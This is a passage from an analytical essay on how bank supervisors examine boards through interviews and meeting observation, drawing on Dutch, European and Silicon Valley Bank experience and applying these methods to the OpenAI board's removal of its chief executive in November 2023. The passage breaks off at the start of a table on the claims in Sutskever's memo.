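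An interview can reveal things that good minutes leave out because they never happened in the meeting. The most important is probably disagreement that a director kept to herself. DNB's interviewers have met senior executives who were unhappy with the direction a colleague was taking. When the interviewers asked whether they had told him, one kind of answer was that he "simply never listens". Accurate minutes of such a board would show agreement. The near-unanimous votes in the Israeli study could also conceal unspoken disagreement.

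Directors can also describe what happened before the meeting and admit difficulties that minutes would probably not record. On one large supervisory board with members of several nationalities, a small group received information in advance and had far more influence than the other members. The chairman, who belonged to this group, told the examiners he had not realised how hard he would find it to listen to alternative views when he was used to explaining to new members how the board did things.

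Expertise can divide a board too. After the crisis, many boards set up specialist finance and risk committees, and the other members came to depend on them. Some committees took the time to keep their colleagues informed, but in others the experts answered questions irritably, and the non-experts became reluctant to ask simple but fundamental ones. An AI company's board with two or three machine-learning researchers could easily have the same problem. Interviews can help reveal it, because non-expert directors can describe questions they decided not to ask.

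The invented bank from the previous section shows how interviews and papers work together. From the short version of its minutes, the examiner could not tell who had brought the proposed property-lending limit down from $3 billion to $2.3 billion. She could now ask the chief risk officer, the finance director and one of the directors, Ms Adeyemi, separately. If Ms Adeyemi and the chief risk officer both remember her awkward question about missed construction deadlines, the examiner has matching accounts from a director and a manager. If the finance director says he had already talked management down to $2.3 billion the day before the meeting, his emails should confirm it, and the committee deserves less credit.

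An examiner could ask an independent director the following questions about a decision like this one. The questions about whose view settled the matter, undiscussed risks and rejected opportunities are adapted from DNB's brochure, and the rest are illustrations.

| Question | What the answer could reveal | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| When did you first hear about this proposal, and from whom? | A decision taken before the meeting | Emails and the date of the board pack |
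| Whose view settled it, and why? | Who has influence, whatever their title | The other directors' answers |
| Which risks did nobody discuss? | Gaps in the papers, or subjects the board avoids | The risk department's files |
| When did you last disagree with the chief executive, and what did you do? | Doubts that she kept to herself or raised in private | The chief executive's account |
| Has the board ever turned down a good opportunity because it did not fit the strategy? | Whether the board's own limits restrain it | Earlier board papers |
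| If you doubted a board paper, whom would you call? | Whether she has a source outside top management | Whether that person has ever heard from her |

The last column matters because directors have reasons not to answer candidly. They may like their colleagues or need to keep working with them. A director who says that nobody challenged the chief executive is also admitting that she didn't. On a board of six, colleagues may be able to tell who said something even if the supervisor removes the name. A director who has lost an argument may also use the interview to continue it. DNB's *Leading by example* (2013), a summary of its early findings, describes a management board that thought its supervisory board was out to "grill" it, while the supervisory board found the managers defensive. An examiner who interviewed only one of the boards could have found its account plausible and missed the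 other's view.

DNB responds partly by building trust. It says interviewees are often surprised to have told the examiners more than they intended. It also argues that perceptions are evidence in their own right. If four directors believe the chief executive punishes disagreement, they will keep quiet whether or not he does. This is a fair point about why a board is silent, but a supervisor needs to know whether the chief executive actually bullied directors before she removes him for it.

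### Watching a meeting

When DNB observes a board, two examiners attend and mainly watch how the directors conduct the meeting, rather than its subject matter. They note who speaks, how often, and whether what they say makes any difference. They watch whom the chairman calls on, how much room other views get, and who really leads the discussion. They also look at posture, facial expressions and whether people listen. DNB's list of bad practices includes directors using their phones and holding private conversations. It also includes a board whose members always sit in the same seats and give their views in the same order, which leaves the last speaker with little to add.

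Observers see some small but revealing exchanges that a secretary would be unlikely to record. At one meeting, a director asked a question to clarify something in the minutes, and a colleague told him that he "should read more carefully". That reply may make the director hesitate before asking another question.

At another company, the chief executive and the finance chief whispered to each other several times while the chairman was speaking. The chief executive sat an arm's length from the table with his arms folded, looking through his papers. Another member stared at the ceiling and often looked out of the window. The examiners got the impression that the directors did not trust each other. DNB reports that after the meeting, every board member admitted there was an atmosphere of distrust.

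Without that admission, the evidence would be weak. The finance chief might have been whispering a figure the chief executive needed, and people stare at ceilings when they are bored or thinking. The observation was useful because it gave the examiners a suspicion to put to the directors, who confirmed it.

This is roughly how DNB uses observation in general. It says that one meeting is not enough to support major conclusions. It usually attends late in the examination, when it already has a picture from the papers and interviews, and finds that the meeting "solidifies" that picture. The 2013 brochure likewise says that observations help examiners interpret what they heard in interviews. By coming late, examiners know what to look for, but they can also be biased by what they have already heard. Someone who has spent weeks hearing that a chief executive is domineering will probably notice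 every interruption he makes. To make the meeting a test of their picture, the examiners could write down beforehand what they expect to see and what would change their minds.

The data on Israeli boards support DNB's caution about single meetings. The boards showed some sign of activity in 63% of their meetings, so a visitor to one randomly chosen meeting would have had a 37% chance of seeing none. DNB attends one or two meetings, and with two the chance falls to about 14%, if what happens in one does not depend on the other. A quiet meeting is therefore poor evidence that a board is passive, particularly if the agenda was routine.

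People may also behave differently because someone is watching. Alex Wynaendts, chief executive of the insurer Aegon, told a Dutch magazine that he had wondered whether having observers would work, but that the meeting felt totally normal within minutes. He may be right, but a chief executive is not the best judge of whether his colleagues are behaving normally, and he had reason to speak well of his supervisor.

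Being observed probably mostly makes boards look better than they are. Directors who know that supervisors value challenge can prepare a few searching questions, and a chairman can take care to invite everyone's views. Because they have little reason to pretend to be worse than they are, bad behaviour in front of observers is stronger evidence than good behaviour. For example, the whispering executives knew that DNB was in the room. There are exceptions, because some directors might speak less than usual, for example to avoid embarrassing the chief executive in front of officials.

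Directors can listen to each other carefully while discussing a paper that omits the main risk, and examiners who concentrate on manners and speaking time could miss the omission.

### What DNB has found

By 2015, DNB had carried out more than 50 examinations. Its table lists 54, though the text gives the total as 52:

| Type of institution | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Banks | 20 |
| Insurance companies | 17 |
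| Pension funds | 11 |
| Trust offices (firms that administer companies for clients) | 6 |

More than half of the boards it assessed had serious problems with their culture. Three patterns recurred:

- The chief executive dominated, and the other members were docile or had no way to voice constructive disagreement.
- The board strayed from its own strategy or objectives and took risky decisions that lost money.
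- People made decisions informally, so that the formal organisation no longer mattered.

The third is the hardest to detect from documents or by watching a meeting. An examiner could miss it unless she asks directors when they first heard of a proposal and whether they could still have stopped it.

DNB's earlier summary, based on about 30 institutions in 2011 and 2012, gives more detail on how leaders shut down debate. Some chairs stated their own view at the start. Others let everyone speak and then announced a decision that ignored what they had heard. An examiner who measured only speaking time would think the second kind of chair ran a good debate. Under weak chairs, meetings became chaotic and difficult issues went undiscussed. DNB also found supervisory boards that were not critical enough of management, and management boards that only appeared unanimous.

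Few of the organisations had done anything systematic to encourage critical discussion. Where it existed, it often depended on who happened to be on the board. DNB suggested some simple remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate, or using a first meeting only to explore the facts and making the decision at a later one. An examiner can check whether a board has adopted these remedies more easily than whether it has followed advice to be more open.

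The figure for serious problems does not mean that half of all Dutch financial boards were bad, because DNB chooses whom to examine according to risk, and in some cases its supervisors were already worried. DNB also decides what counts as serious. The 2015 total includes the examinations reported in 2013, so the two publications do not independently confirm each other. Because supervisory information is confidential, DNB publishes its cases without names and in little detail, so outsiders cannot check them. The findings are good evidence that these problems occur and that examiners can find signs of them, but weak evidence of how common the problems are.

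DNB describes the results of an examination as a snapshot and says that supervisors probably cannot hear and see everything relevant.

### The European Central Bank's lighter practice

In June 2016, Danièle Nouy, then the European Central Bank's top banking supervisor, told a conference in Frankfurt that supervisors might attend all or part of a bank's board meeting "from time to time". *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns* (Koranyi, 2016) reported her saying that supervisors could observe how effectively the board functioned in practice and present matters to it, such as the outcome of the annual supervisory review or specific concerns about risk.

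These purposes can conflict. A supervisor who opens the meeting by warning about property lending will probably hear the directors ask about it. She learns how they respond to bad news from an official, which is useful, but not whether they would have raised the subject themselves. To learn that, she should watch the ordinary business first and present her concerns at the end, or come back for another meeting.

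Occasional attendance costs less than DNB's full examination and disturbs the bank less, but it gives the supervisor less to compare the meeting with. Even if she has read the minutes and knows the bank well, she will find it harder to tell whether the board is usually tense or was tense only that day unless she has also interviewed the directors about a particular decision.

DNB's legal case for examining behaviour rests partly on Dutch law, which requires a bank to organise its business so that its operations are controlled and sound. It also rests on European guidelines, issued under an EU banking directive, which call for the directors who oversee management to be ready and able to challenge it. DNB reasons that it needs suitable methods for judging whether they do. The directive applies across the euro area, so the European Central Bank could make a similar argument.

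DNB still had to persuade people that this was its business. In the handbook's foreword, Frank Elderson, then a DNB executive director and later vice-chair of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, recalled that sceptics inside and outside DNB had asked whether it was exceeding its remit and doing consultants' work. He answered that DNB's task is to safeguard financial stability, so it must watch anything that could endanger that stability, including how people at a bank behave. This justification could cover almost anything a bank does. It supports a supervisor's right to judge a board's behaviour, but an unwilling board could still ask which rule entitles the supervisor to sit in on its meetings.

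## Has this scrutiny made bank boards better?

These examinations have not clearly been shown to work. That would take evidence that directors behave differently afterwards, and that banks whose directors behave better get into less trouble. Most of the evidence on directors' behaviour comes from people involved in the examinations, and there is little evidence that better behaviour prevents failures. A bank that objects to observers in its boardroom therefore has a stronger case than it would if the examinations clearly worked.

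### What people in the Dutch programme thought

Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, interviewed 25 people about DNB's examinations of behaviour and culture. The interviewees were DNB staff, executives of supervised firms, and lawyers and consultants who advise those firms. The researchers invited people widely and interviewed everyone who accepted. They believe they reached every DNB employee who had planned or run the programme up to early 2017. Several bankers declined, and one large bank turned the request down after its executive board discussed it. The researchers acknowledge that the bankers who had the worst experiences may be missing. They say they aimed to describe the programme, and they expressly declined to judge whether it worked.

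Supervised bankers most valued having to reflect on themselves. One called the examination "very fruitful", despite disliking some remarks about their own leadership style. Others appreciated advice from organisational psychologists, whom they would not normally meet during a bank examination. Many of the bankers' suggestions would have meant more supervision: more time on site, longer interviews, attention to lower levels of the bank, and more return visits.

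They also had complaints. One banker described a "tsunami of data gathering" and thought that a thoroughly unpleasant manager could pass for a good one by sending in every form on time. One interviewee said older directors were annoyed at having a 32-year-old in the room judging their work. Some objected that DNB was enforcing standards that no legislature had passed. For example, DNB disapproves of domineering chief executives, but no Dutch law bans them.

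Bankers and DNB staff disagreed most sharply about sanctions. Many bankers believed that a bad examination would count against them in DNB's separate test of whether each director is fit and proper to hold office. DNB staff told the researchers there was no direct link, though some accepted that concerns could reach other supervisors through routine information sharing.

This belief may explain much of the programme's effect. A lawyer who had advised many boards credited DNB with getting supervisory boards to start asking tougher questions and investigating management's decisions. This is the most relevant testimony in the study for independent directors. But the lawyer also thought almost none of this change would have happened if directors had not feared for their jobs. If so, a supervisor who copied DNB's interviews and observations but had no power over directors' jobs might achieve much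 less.

The researchers also heard about individual cases. DNB persuaded one clearly dysfunctional chief executive to leave, and he later thanked it because he had known he was wrong for the job. At another firm, a board member was openly angry about the findings, but two years later the firm had made the proposed changes. At a third, little changed and the resentment lasted. Examinations evidently sometimes change a board, but a few remembered cases don't give a success rate.

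Conley and colleagues conclude that the programme had a fairly good reception but that its tangible effect remained unproven. They suspect that the good reception depends on Dutch business culture, so the method may not transfer to larger banking systems.

### The central bank marks its own work

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) looked back at its programme in *Moving from reflex to reflection* (January 2023), which covers examinations since 2015 at 19 banks, nine of them foreign banks based in the euro area. DNB's main criticism, which gives the paper its title, is that directors react to a problem with a quick fix when they should ask what caused it.

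DNB reports that most of the 19 banks had worked to improve how they make decisions. Executive boards spent more time preparing, shared information earlier, and more often recorded their risk and compliance officers' opinions of proposals, which also gives examiners more to read. At about half the banks, employees saw senior management as good role models. DNB saw more reflection on persistent habits and deliberate attempts to change them at banks it had examined several times.

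The remaining problems were close to the ones this kind of supervision is meant to fix. At half of the banks, DNB still had concerns about how the executive board made decisions and about the supervisory board's role. Supervisory boards often heard about decisions too late, received poor papers and had little time for discussion. About half of the banks did not involve their control functions enough, and half thought their risk culture was better than it was. One bank's leaders considered themselves "invincible" at managing risk. When executives fell out, supervisory boards tended to step in late and replace one or two people, after which the same conflict usually came back.

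DNB has an interest in its programme looking successful, and it chose the banks, set the standard, carried out the examinations and judged the progress. Its 2015 figures also covered institutions other than banks, so the two periods are not directly comparable. Some of the banks DNB examined because it was worried about them would probably have improved anyway, since firms in an unusually bad state tend to return towards normal. DNB itself mentions other pressures on the banks, including higher expectations from the public and from other supervisors.

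The unflattering parts of the review are more credible, since DNB gained nothing by publishing them. DNB admits that supervisors may reinforce the habits they criticise. A bank that receives detailed questions and a list of required measures will probably respond with quick fixes. DNB also found that its wish for open conversation sometimes conflicted with the need to send a clear message, and that this conflict could make banks less willing to admit a risk.

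### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent mainly to technology and life-science companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover. The bank put much of the money into long-dated securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

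Nine months earlier, in a letter of 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2023) had told the directors that their oversight was inadequate. The directors had not sufficiently challenged management on the risk information they received, and too few of them had experience managing risk at a large financial firm. The risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer. The risk and audit committees also relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, which gave him great influence over the two people who were supposed to check his work.

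This letter is better evidence for examining boards than the inquiries into HBOS and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, because the examiners wrote it before they knew the bank would fail. They judged the board against SR 21-3, the Federal Reserve's guidance on effective boards, and found real weaknesses, but this did not prevent the failure.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct in April 2023. It includes an account of how supervisors rated the bank's governance over several years, Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, from which most of this timeline comes:

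| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Risk management needed significant work to meet guidance | Rated management 2, or satisfactory |
| April 2020 | The risk function lacked authority, tools and resources | Rated management 2 |
| May 2021 | Management was slow to identify some risks for itself | Rated management 2 |
| November 2021 | Basic weaknesses in managing liquidity | Issued six findings and postponed the next rating |
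| May 2022 | The board, the risk programme and internal audit were all ineffective | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses | Cut management to 3, and governance and controls to "Deficient-1" |
| March 2023 | Weaknesses in oversight, liquidity and other areas | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

Supervisors mostly failed to see the financial danger. They rated SVB's liquidity as strong until 2021, partly because the usual measures for smaller banks made its deposits look stable. SVB had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2020 and 2021, examiners noticed deficiencies in how it managed that risk, but they only gave advice until November 2022, when they issued a formal finding. When they downgraded the bank's governance in August 2022, they still rated its liquidity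 and capital as satisfactory.

The supervisors' main failure with the board was that they were slow to act on what they knew. A new, more experienced team took over in 2021 and considered a downgrade that autumn. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory in May, and the new one was reluctant to reverse that within seven months without more examination work. Staff at the Federal Reserve's headquarters let it postpone the rating to gather support for a downgrade. Drafting the enforcement agreement then took more than seven months.

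The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the same review describes a culture of seeking consensus and repeatedly asking for more evidence. Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about SVB's information technology because they did not expect policymakers to support it.

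The two failures also made each other worse. Supervisors treated SVB's strong profits as partly offsetting its weak governance, and in August 2022 they agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be threatened. If they had understood the interest-rate risk, they would probably have treated the board's weaknesses as urgent. They could have recommended an enforcement action limiting the bank's risk-taking until it fixed its controls.

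Even that might have been too late, because SVB's rapid growth was over by the end of 2021 and it already held many of the securities that later lost value. A stronger board would have been most useful in 2019 or 2020, when supervisors were calling the existing one satisfactory. Nobody can know whether stronger directors would have stopped the bank buying so many long-dated securities, but they would have had reason to ask why it kept breaking its own limits.

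The examination had some effect. The chief executive decided to replace the chief risk officer, who left in April 2022, but the bank took until December to find a successor. It also hired risk staff with experience of large banks. The Federal Reserve found that management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the liquidity problems until November 2022, more than five months after supervisors had criticised the directors for not challenging what management told them. In the Federal Reserve's view, the directors often treated supervisors' findings as a matter of compliance.

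This account has the same weakness as DNB's review, because the Federal Reserve was examining itself. Its inspector general, who is more independent, reached a similar view of the bank in the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which blamed management for pursuing growth without the controls to manage its risks.

Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, puts more emphasis on misplaced attention. According to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, she has said that the Federal Reserve took its "eye off the ball" and was "distracted". The Federal Reserve's list of findings that were still open when SVB failed gives this some support. The seven governance findings on it from 2019 to early 2021 all concern technology, data or vendors. The 2022 finding about the board instead concerned whether directors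 were testing what management told them about risk. Examiners who had applied that question to the interest-rate figures might have seen the danger sooner.

The Federal Reserve has since ordered another review. It describes the first one, on its page about the *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, as the work of internal staff with limited time and scope. In a letter of 3 June published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators disputed the independence of the new reviewer, the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences, because it appeared to be closely connected to Randal Quarles. He was vice chair for supervision when the Federal Reserve loosened its rules for banks of SVB's size in 2019. By July the firm had asked for an extension, according to a Politico report cited in another letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

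### Objections to supervising boards

Supervisors may be captured, meaning they come to serve the firms they watch. An examiner who has worked with the same directors for years may find it hard to call them ineffective. The usual remedy is to rotate examiners. The SVB case offers limited support for this, because a new team identified within months problems that the old team had excused. But the new team also had about 20 people, compared with about eight before, and applied stricter standards, so rotation may not explain all of the improvement.

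Rotation does not help if the pressure comes from above. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, senators asked Bowman about reports that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her. If these allegations are true, a bank that dislikes an examiner's view of its board can go to the examiner's boss. Examiners can partly guard against this by putting their findings in writing, if the agency eventually publishes them. Because the Federal Reserve released the 2022 letter, outsiders can compare what SVB's examiners found with what their superiors did about it.

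Another complaint is that boards perform for the observers. Some of the bankers whom Conley and colleagues interviewed said boards couldn't keep this up, and one recalled that his colleagues had agreed to behave well, then forgot about the observers after five minutes. But a chief executive said his directors acted so strangely in front of DNB that he asked them what was happening. His board also settled its disagreements before the observed meeting because it feared DNB would mistake them for dysfunction. A consultant said clients postponed sensitive subjects until the observers had gone.

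These boards were hiding the behaviour that DNB most wants to see. A board that mistakenly thinks disagreement will count against it may therefore look more docile than it is. Supervisors can tell directors that they welcome open argument, and ask in interviews what the board discussed before the meeting. Conley and colleagues suggest more observation, checked against interviews with people lower in the organisation.

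Supervision can also overload a board with process. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors could not have told its directors which of the 31 might destroy the bank, because they had not recognised the main danger themselves. Fewer findings, ranked by the harm they could cause, would give directors a better chance of dealing with the most serious one.

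DNB tries to avoid box-ticking by judging each board against broad principles. It tried a numerical measure of culture in an early pilot and abandoned it. Some bankers want measurable standards because they consider DNB's judgements arbitrary, while others think such standards would produce the box-ticking they dislike. Both objections are reasonable, and none of the critics in the study proposed a method that would satisfy everyone.

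Finally, supervision may weaken directors' sense that the bank is their responsibility. One adviser told Conley and colleagues that Dutch bankers had begun to wait for DNB to tell them what to do. The risk is greater if an official has a permanent seat on the board, as in India. There, the government appoints a director to each nationalised bank on the recommendation of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and banking supervisor. This nominee votes on decisions that the Reserve Bank may later have to criticise.

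Raghuram Rajan, governor of the Reserve Bank from 2013 to 2016, opposed the arrangement. He told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that the nominees had no experience of commercial lending and could only try to ensure that banks followed their processes. He thought they gave a false impression that the regulator was in control, and said nearly every governor had asked the government for permission to withdraw them.

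Earlier that year, Punjab National Bank, which had a supervisor's nominee on its board, disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion. Employees at a Mumbai branch had issued guarantees without entering them in the bank's main computer system. This proves little about nominees, because no director could have found the fraud in board papers that left it out. But it illustrates Rajan's worry, since customers might have thought the bank was safer because of the nominee.

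The objection applies much less to the Dutch and European practice of occasional attendance. An observer without a vote shares no responsibility for the decision, and she leaves when the meeting ends. She can still blur responsibility if directors treat her silence as approval, so she should tell them at the start not to.

### The missing comparison

The best test would be to compare boards that supervisors had examined closely with similar boards they had not, and see which banks did better over the following years. Neither the Dutch interviews nor DNB's review has a comparison group, and SVB is a single case.

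Researchers have made comparisons of this kind for bank supervision as a whole. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so a bank in one district can get more attention than a bank of the same size in another. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared similar banks across districts and found that those that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

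Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a reduction in supervision. In 1983 a regulator of American savings institutions moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of the office's staff left, and examinations in the district fell sharply. Institutions there then took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere.

These studies are good evidence that supervision as a whole restrains risk-taking. But examiners also check loans, capital and accounts, and the studies cannot separate the effect of those checks from the effect of reading minutes and interviewing directors. The work on boards might account for much of the benefit or none of it.

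DNB cannot examine every bank at once, so it could run a better test by choosing at random which of several banks with similar risk to examine first. After two years, it could compare the banks it examined first with the rest on facts that do not depend on its opinion, such as how often they broke their risk limits and how long they took to fix audit findings. The Netherlands has so few large banks that only a big effect would show up clearly. The European Central Bank supervises more than 100 banks directly and could run a larger trial.

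### Supervisors are stepping back

Without waiting for such a test, American supervisors have moved away from judging boards. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve published principles telling its examiners to focus on material financial risks and not get distracted by processes and documentation. The revision of CAMELS described earlier has a similar aim. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting their formal findings largely to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances.

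The Federal Reserve also changed its rating system for large financial institutions in November 2025. Previously, a firm with a "Deficient-1" rating in any of the three components could not count as well managed, which restricted its freedom to expand. A firm can now have one such rating and still qualify. In August 2022, SVB's parent company had one, for governance, and satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity. Under the new rule, it would have counted as well managed seven months before it failed. The bank itself would still have had its CAMELS downgrade.

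SR 21-3 is supervisory guidance and has never been binding. The Federal Reserve adopted a rule in April 2021 confirming that such guidance does not have the force of law. Examiners can tell a board that it falls short of the guidance, as they told SVB's board, but they need another legal basis to compel a change.

Supporters of the new approach can fairly say that the old one did not save SVB. But SVB's supervisors delayed partly because they saw no material financial risk, and the new rules give examiners more reason to wait until they see one. The new rules might still have helped if they had led examiners to study SVB's interest-rate risk in 2020.

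The European Central Bank is softening its guidance while still insisting that governance matters. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026) announced in June that the ECB would drop its draft guide on governance and risk culture, which had drawn over 1,000 comments since 2024. A report on good practices will replace the guide in early 2027, and banks need not follow any of these practices if other arrangements that comply with the law suit them better. Elderson still calls bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" of trouble at a bank. SVB fits that description, since supervisors called its board ineffective while they still considered its capital and liquidity satisfactory.

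## What would a supervisor have found at OpenAI before and during November 2023?

OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive in November 2023 because they no longer trusted him, and reinstated him within days. No supervisor had the right to read their papers or interview them, so any claim about what one would have found is an inference. But several of the people involved have since testified under oath in a lawsuit, and their testimony helps show which problems an outsider could have seen and how early.

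### The removal and the return

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, tells him by video call, and takes Brockman off the board. Brockman resigns from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive |
| 18 or 19 November | Directors discuss merging OpenAI with Anthropic |
| 20 November | Over 500 employees have signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resign |
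| 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman and Brockman |
| 29 November | Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, announce the terms to staff |
| 8 December | A committee of the new board hires the law firm WilmerHale to review the events |
| March 2024 | The review ends and Altman rejoins the board |

Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work. They gave no examples.

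Most of the inside evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawyers. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and sued Altman and the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk vowed to appeal. The jurors never weighed the merits of the case, so their verdict doesn't show whether the former directors described Altman accurately.

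The witnesses all had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats over this dispute. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible. Altman was defending his job, since Musk wanted the court to remove him.

Altman's reported answers in court were general. He said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," and disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

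The grades below assume a supervisor with a bank examiner's powers. She can obtain minutes, board packs and internal records, and she interviews each director and senior executive in private once a year. A problem is "visible in routine papers" if she could find it by comparing the board's papers with the company's own records, "visible only in interviews" if she would learn of it only by being told, and "not visible" if both methods would probably have failed. The earliest date is when the evidence first existed, though she might have looked much later or never.

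### What the outside directors did not know

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned about it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), and in a 2024 interview she named Twitter. She presumably meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI. OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT was a research release built on a model that had already been available for months.

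An examiner could check Toner's account by comparing the board packs for autumn 2022 with the company's release schedule. If no pack mentioned ChatGPT, the examiner would have a finding at her first review after the launch. She could also ask each outside director when they first heard of the product. But she would probably have treated the omission as minor, because few people expected ChatGPT to matter so much. A more useful question would have been which releases the directors had told management they wanted to hear about in advance.

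Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund was probably easier to find. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and Altman legally owned it until 2024. Toner said in the 2024 interview that he had not told the board he owned it. Fortune (2024) reported that she accused him of repeated dishonesty in the same interview. *An OA update*, a forum post discussing a New York Times story, says that directors confronted him about the fund, but this account is second-hand. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it. Both accounts could be true, because Altman could have had no financial interest in the fund and still not told the board that he owned it.

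A bank examiner would compare each director's declared interests with the legal documents of connected companies. The OpenAI Startup Fund's documents must have named its owner, so any discrepancy would have existed from 2021. The examiner would then have to find out whether Altman had hidden his ownership or thought it too unimportant to mention.

OpenAI seems to have handled another of Altman's interests properly. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports the testimony of Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, about a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had stakes. Both men disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis still thought the deal was an outlier and a large bet on unproven technology. An examiner would expect the minutes to record the disclosure and the abstentions. Unless Zilis had raised her concerns in the meeting,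 the examiner would learn of them only by asking her.

Zilis also had a conflict of interest. She worked for Musk's companies and had twins with him in 2021, which they agreed to keep confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. Brockman testified that the board let her stay because she had described the relationship as platonic (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Zilis testified that the relationship did not affect her conduct as a director. Before July 2022, an examiner could not have learned from board papers that Musk was the father, and few would have thought to ask. But her work for Musk was already a reason to question her independence.

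### What the board heard about safety

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed potentially risky models before release. Toner testified that Altman did not give directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. By her account, the directors learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety board review, and Altman told directors that it did not need one.

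Some evidence from outside the trial supports this. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. It reports that before Altman's removal, directors had found he "had not been forthcoming" about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew in 2023, but he had only heard about it second-hand. In his memo, he had accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the safety board, but Sutskever had not asked Kwon.

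An examiner could have resolved much of this from records. The safety board presumably kept a list of the models it had reviewed, and from early 2023 the examiner could have compared that list with the release dates and with what management told the directors. If GPT-4 Turbo was missing, she would have checked whether the safety board's rules required a new review for an updated version of an approved model. Altman may have been right that they did not. If he was wrong, she would have had to interview him and whoever had advised him to learn whether he was mistaken or knew that what he said was false.

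David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely tells others that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was answering a hypothetical question, according to Piedmont Exedra. His point is still useful to a supervisor, who would want to know whether directors could rely on what management told them, even before she knew whether a model had done any harm.

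### What executives kept to themselves

Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible while most directors seemed friendly with Altman, but several of them then left in quick succession. Until he told Toner about his concerns, he had not had much contact with her or McCauley in 2023, so two directors who could have investigated his grave doubts had heard little from him.

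DNB's interviewers found the same sort of silence among Dutch executives. If an examiner had asked Sutskever in early 2023 when he last disagreed with the chief executive and what he did about it, he might have told her everything. But he was cautious, and would have needed a good reason to trust an official he had met once or twice. He later kept his memo from Altman because he feared Altman would "find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear", and he sent it by disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks.

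Sutskever sent the 52-page memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. He thought D'Angelo had probably requested it, after asking whether Sutskever had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, including text messages between Altman and Brockman and her own written review of Altman. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which is not public, though various lawyers have it.

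An examiner would have learned of the memo only if Sutskever or a recipient told her, since it would not have been in a board pack. She should then have treated it as a list of claims to check, because most of its contents had come through one person.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have been asked |
|---|---|---|
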